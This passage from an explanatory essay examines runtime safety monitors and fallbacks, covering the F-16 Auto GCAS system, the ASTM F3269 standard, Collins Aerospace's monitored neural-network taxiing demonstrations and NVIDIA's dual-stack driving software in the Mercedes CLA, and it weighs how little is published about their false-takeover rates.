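The problem is harder because crashes are rare. If one flight in 100,000 would end in a collision with the ground, and a system wrongly takes over on 1% of flights, it would make about 1,000 unwanted recoveries for each crash it prevented. Even with one wrong takeover in 10,000 flights, it would make ten. Many of the robot detectors described earlier have false-rejection rates above 10%, which would make them useless in this aircraft.

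### Aircraft saved, and the missing count

The flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate was probably below 0.2%. But the crews must have been provoking the recoveries, which averaged 16 per flight, so the tests do not show how often the system would interrupt an ordinary mission.

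The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In one case, in May 2016, a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright, according to *Fruits of Labor* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. That pilot could not have recovered without help, but when a pilot is conscious, it can be harder to know whether they would have pulled up in time.

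AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Checking this estimate requires counting the crashes that equipped aircraft still had, as well as the saves.

The Air Force does not appear to have published a matching count of unwanted recoveries in service, so the false-rejection rate is not publicly known. Unwanted recoveries are probably rare, given the design priorities.

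### A standard for functions that nobody can fully verify

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this pattern into a general design, much like the Simplex architecture. The standards organisation ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aviation checks, such as a neural network or a component from the car industry. In the standard's example of ground collision avoidance, the complex function is the pilot, who can become disoriented or pass out even if licensed.

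As in Simplex, a safety monitor can switch control to a trusted fallback, which the ASTM standard calls a recovery function. The standard allows several recovery functions and adds an input manager, which checks the sensor data before the monitor uses them. Engineers verify these parts to the level the safety assessment requires. They can then improve the complex function with less recertification, although ASTM warns against using the design to excuse a poor complex function.

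The standard sets two limits. The table applies them to an aircraft on a taxiway whose pavement ends 10 m from the centre line. The trigger at 6 m is invented for this example.

| Distance from the centre line | Region | In control |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 m | Nominal | Complex function |
| 6 to 10 m | Recovery | Recovery function |
| More than 10 m | Outside the bounds | The safety system has failed |

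The 4 m between the limits has to cover the whole response, including detecting the problem, switching over and braking. ASTM requires designers to measure how long these steps take.

They must also work out where the protection applies. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each recovery function is known to work, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor is known to detect trouble, the coverage is

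(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what they have in common. At every point in the coverage, at least one monitor and at least one recovery function must work. If the monitor works in all weather but the brakes are proven only on dry ground, the coverage is limited to dry ground, and the aircraft may not rely on the system in the rain. For a robot hand in a cluttered kitchen, nobody can yet list the conditions in which a recovery is sure to work.

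ASTM treats false alarms more leniently than delays. It recommends but does not require an "acceptable false alarm rate", and it leaves the number to the designer. It also recommends preventing rapid switching back and forth.

### A neural network on the taxiway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration based on the 2017 edition of the standard. A neural network estimated from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centre line, and this estimate guided the steering. To provoke mistakes, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon.

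Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional means. The preferred one used GPS, another detected the painted line in the camera image, and the third used motion sensors if the other two were unavailable. The system checked the aircraft's current and predicted distances from the line against set limits, then commanded it to continue normally, slow down or halt.

Slowing down makes a false alarm less disruptive. Suppose the aircraft brakes at 2 m/s² and is drifting 3 degrees away from the line. From 10 m/s it needs 25 m to stop and drifts another 1.3 m sideways. From 5 m/s it needs about 6 m and drifts 0.3 m. The slower aircraft can therefore get closer to the edge before it has to brake, which leaves time for the network to correct its estimate and for the monitors' results to become more certain. Another monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, which helped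 the system decide when to resume normal taxiing. The aircraft in the earlier taxiing study by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone could not resume.

Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe despite the badly trained network. He gives no count of runs or needless stops and does not say whether the aircraft was real or simulated.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a later collision-avoidance demonstration in which a test aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft, the intruder. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a plan. The supervising system predicted the test aircraft's path under each plan, compared both paths with the intruder's, and selected a plan. One trial used a deliberately defective network. Again, there are no success or false-rejection rates, so both demonstrations show that the design can work but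 not how often it does.

### Two driving systems in one car

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a similar arrangement in its driving software, NVIDIA's DRIVE AV. According to NVIDIA, a learned system does the core driving, while a classical safety stack, which is separate conventional driving software, runs in parallel and provides guardrails.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the choice between them in a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). He said that a "policy and safety evaluator" lets the learned system, Alpamayo, drive when the evaluator is confident that Alpamayo can do so safely, and that the classical stack takes over otherwise. This is a company statement, and Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence or what threshold it uses. Confidence can also be misplaced, since some of the robot policies described earlier moved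 smoothly and consistently towards the wrong object.

Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, describes the system differently from Huang. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), she says the car compares the two systems' proposed paths and picks the safest and most comfortable, which is usually the learned system's. Huang describes the learned system as the main driver and the classical stack as its backup. In his version, a false rejection may mean that the classical stack takes over from a learned system that would have driven well. In Tariq's, the car may reject a safe path because the other one is slightly more comfortable.

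"Usually" is also the only indication of how often the classical stack drives, and it could mean 60% of the time or 99.99%. NVIDIA's published descriptions of the software, its Halos safety system and the car's safety award contain no figures for how often the classical stack takes over, how often it does so needlessly, or how it affects collisions. NVIDIA could probably estimate the needless takeovers by using replays to check what the learned system would have done if it had stayed in control. RoboHorizon reports that NVIDIA runs more than a million virtual test replays a day.

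Customers have also had little time to build up a record. In November 2026, Hogan's *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* reported that beta testing of the city-driving feature was about to begin in California, with a wider release in the spring. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* reported that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich would get early access at the end of 2026. Mercedes already offers city driving in China, but with software from another company, Momenta, according to *Mercedes bringt neuen Fahrassistenten in die USA* (2026). The record there would therefore be weak evidence about NVIDIA's two stacks.

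The driver is also a fallback, because the system is classed as Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A low crash rate could therefore reflect good learned driving, timely takeovers by the classical stack, or attentive drivers. A useful service record would have to count takeovers by the classical stack and by the driver separately.

### What the safety award covers

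Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025, out of 49 models tested. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani presents this as recognition of NVIDIA's software as well as the car's crash protection. The tests do cover crash prevention too, including automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance.

The award is good evidence that the car protects people in a crash and that these features work in the test scenarios, but weak evidence about the choice between the two driving systems. A car can pass a braking test whichever software applies the brakes, and a few planned tests cannot measure how often the classical stack interrupts good driving over thousands of kilometres. Kani also notes that cars must earn five stars with standard equipment to qualify, whereas Mercedes sells the city-driving feature as an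 extra, so the award probably covers little of what that feature does.

Kani also lists several outside certificates and assessments, including one for cybersecurity processes and one for the safety of complex electronic systems. These may make a dangerous software fault less likely, but they do not give a takeover rate.

### Safe driving along the wrong route

All these fallbacks mainly protect against physical harm. Auto GCAS would not intervene if a pilot flew safely to the wrong airfield, and an aircraft that followed the centre line of the wrong taxiway would satisfy the three distance monitors in the Collins demonstration.

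On Hogan's test drive in San Francisco, the car came to a junction with two left-turn lanes. It signalled and moved out of the leftmost one because it needed to make another turn a few blocks later. Both lanes could have been safe, so a check on physical safety would have accepted either, but the lane it moved into suited the route better.

A maneuver can also fit the goal but not be safe enough. On La Rocco's drive through Berlin, the car once turned right a little too fast, and a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it. A goal check would have passed the turn because it followed the route, but a stricter safety check might have made the car wait. La Rocco does not report which of the two systems was driving.

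NVIDIA lists route-following among the tasks of its learned models, but Huang describes the evaluator only in terms of safety and confidence. The company's descriptions do not mention a separate test of whether the chosen path follows the route. Such a test would be fairly easy to build, because the feature works only with the navigation switched on, so the car can compare its position with the planned route. Braking hard to stay on the route could cause a collision, but if the car misses a turn, the navigation can calculate a new route while the car keeps driving.
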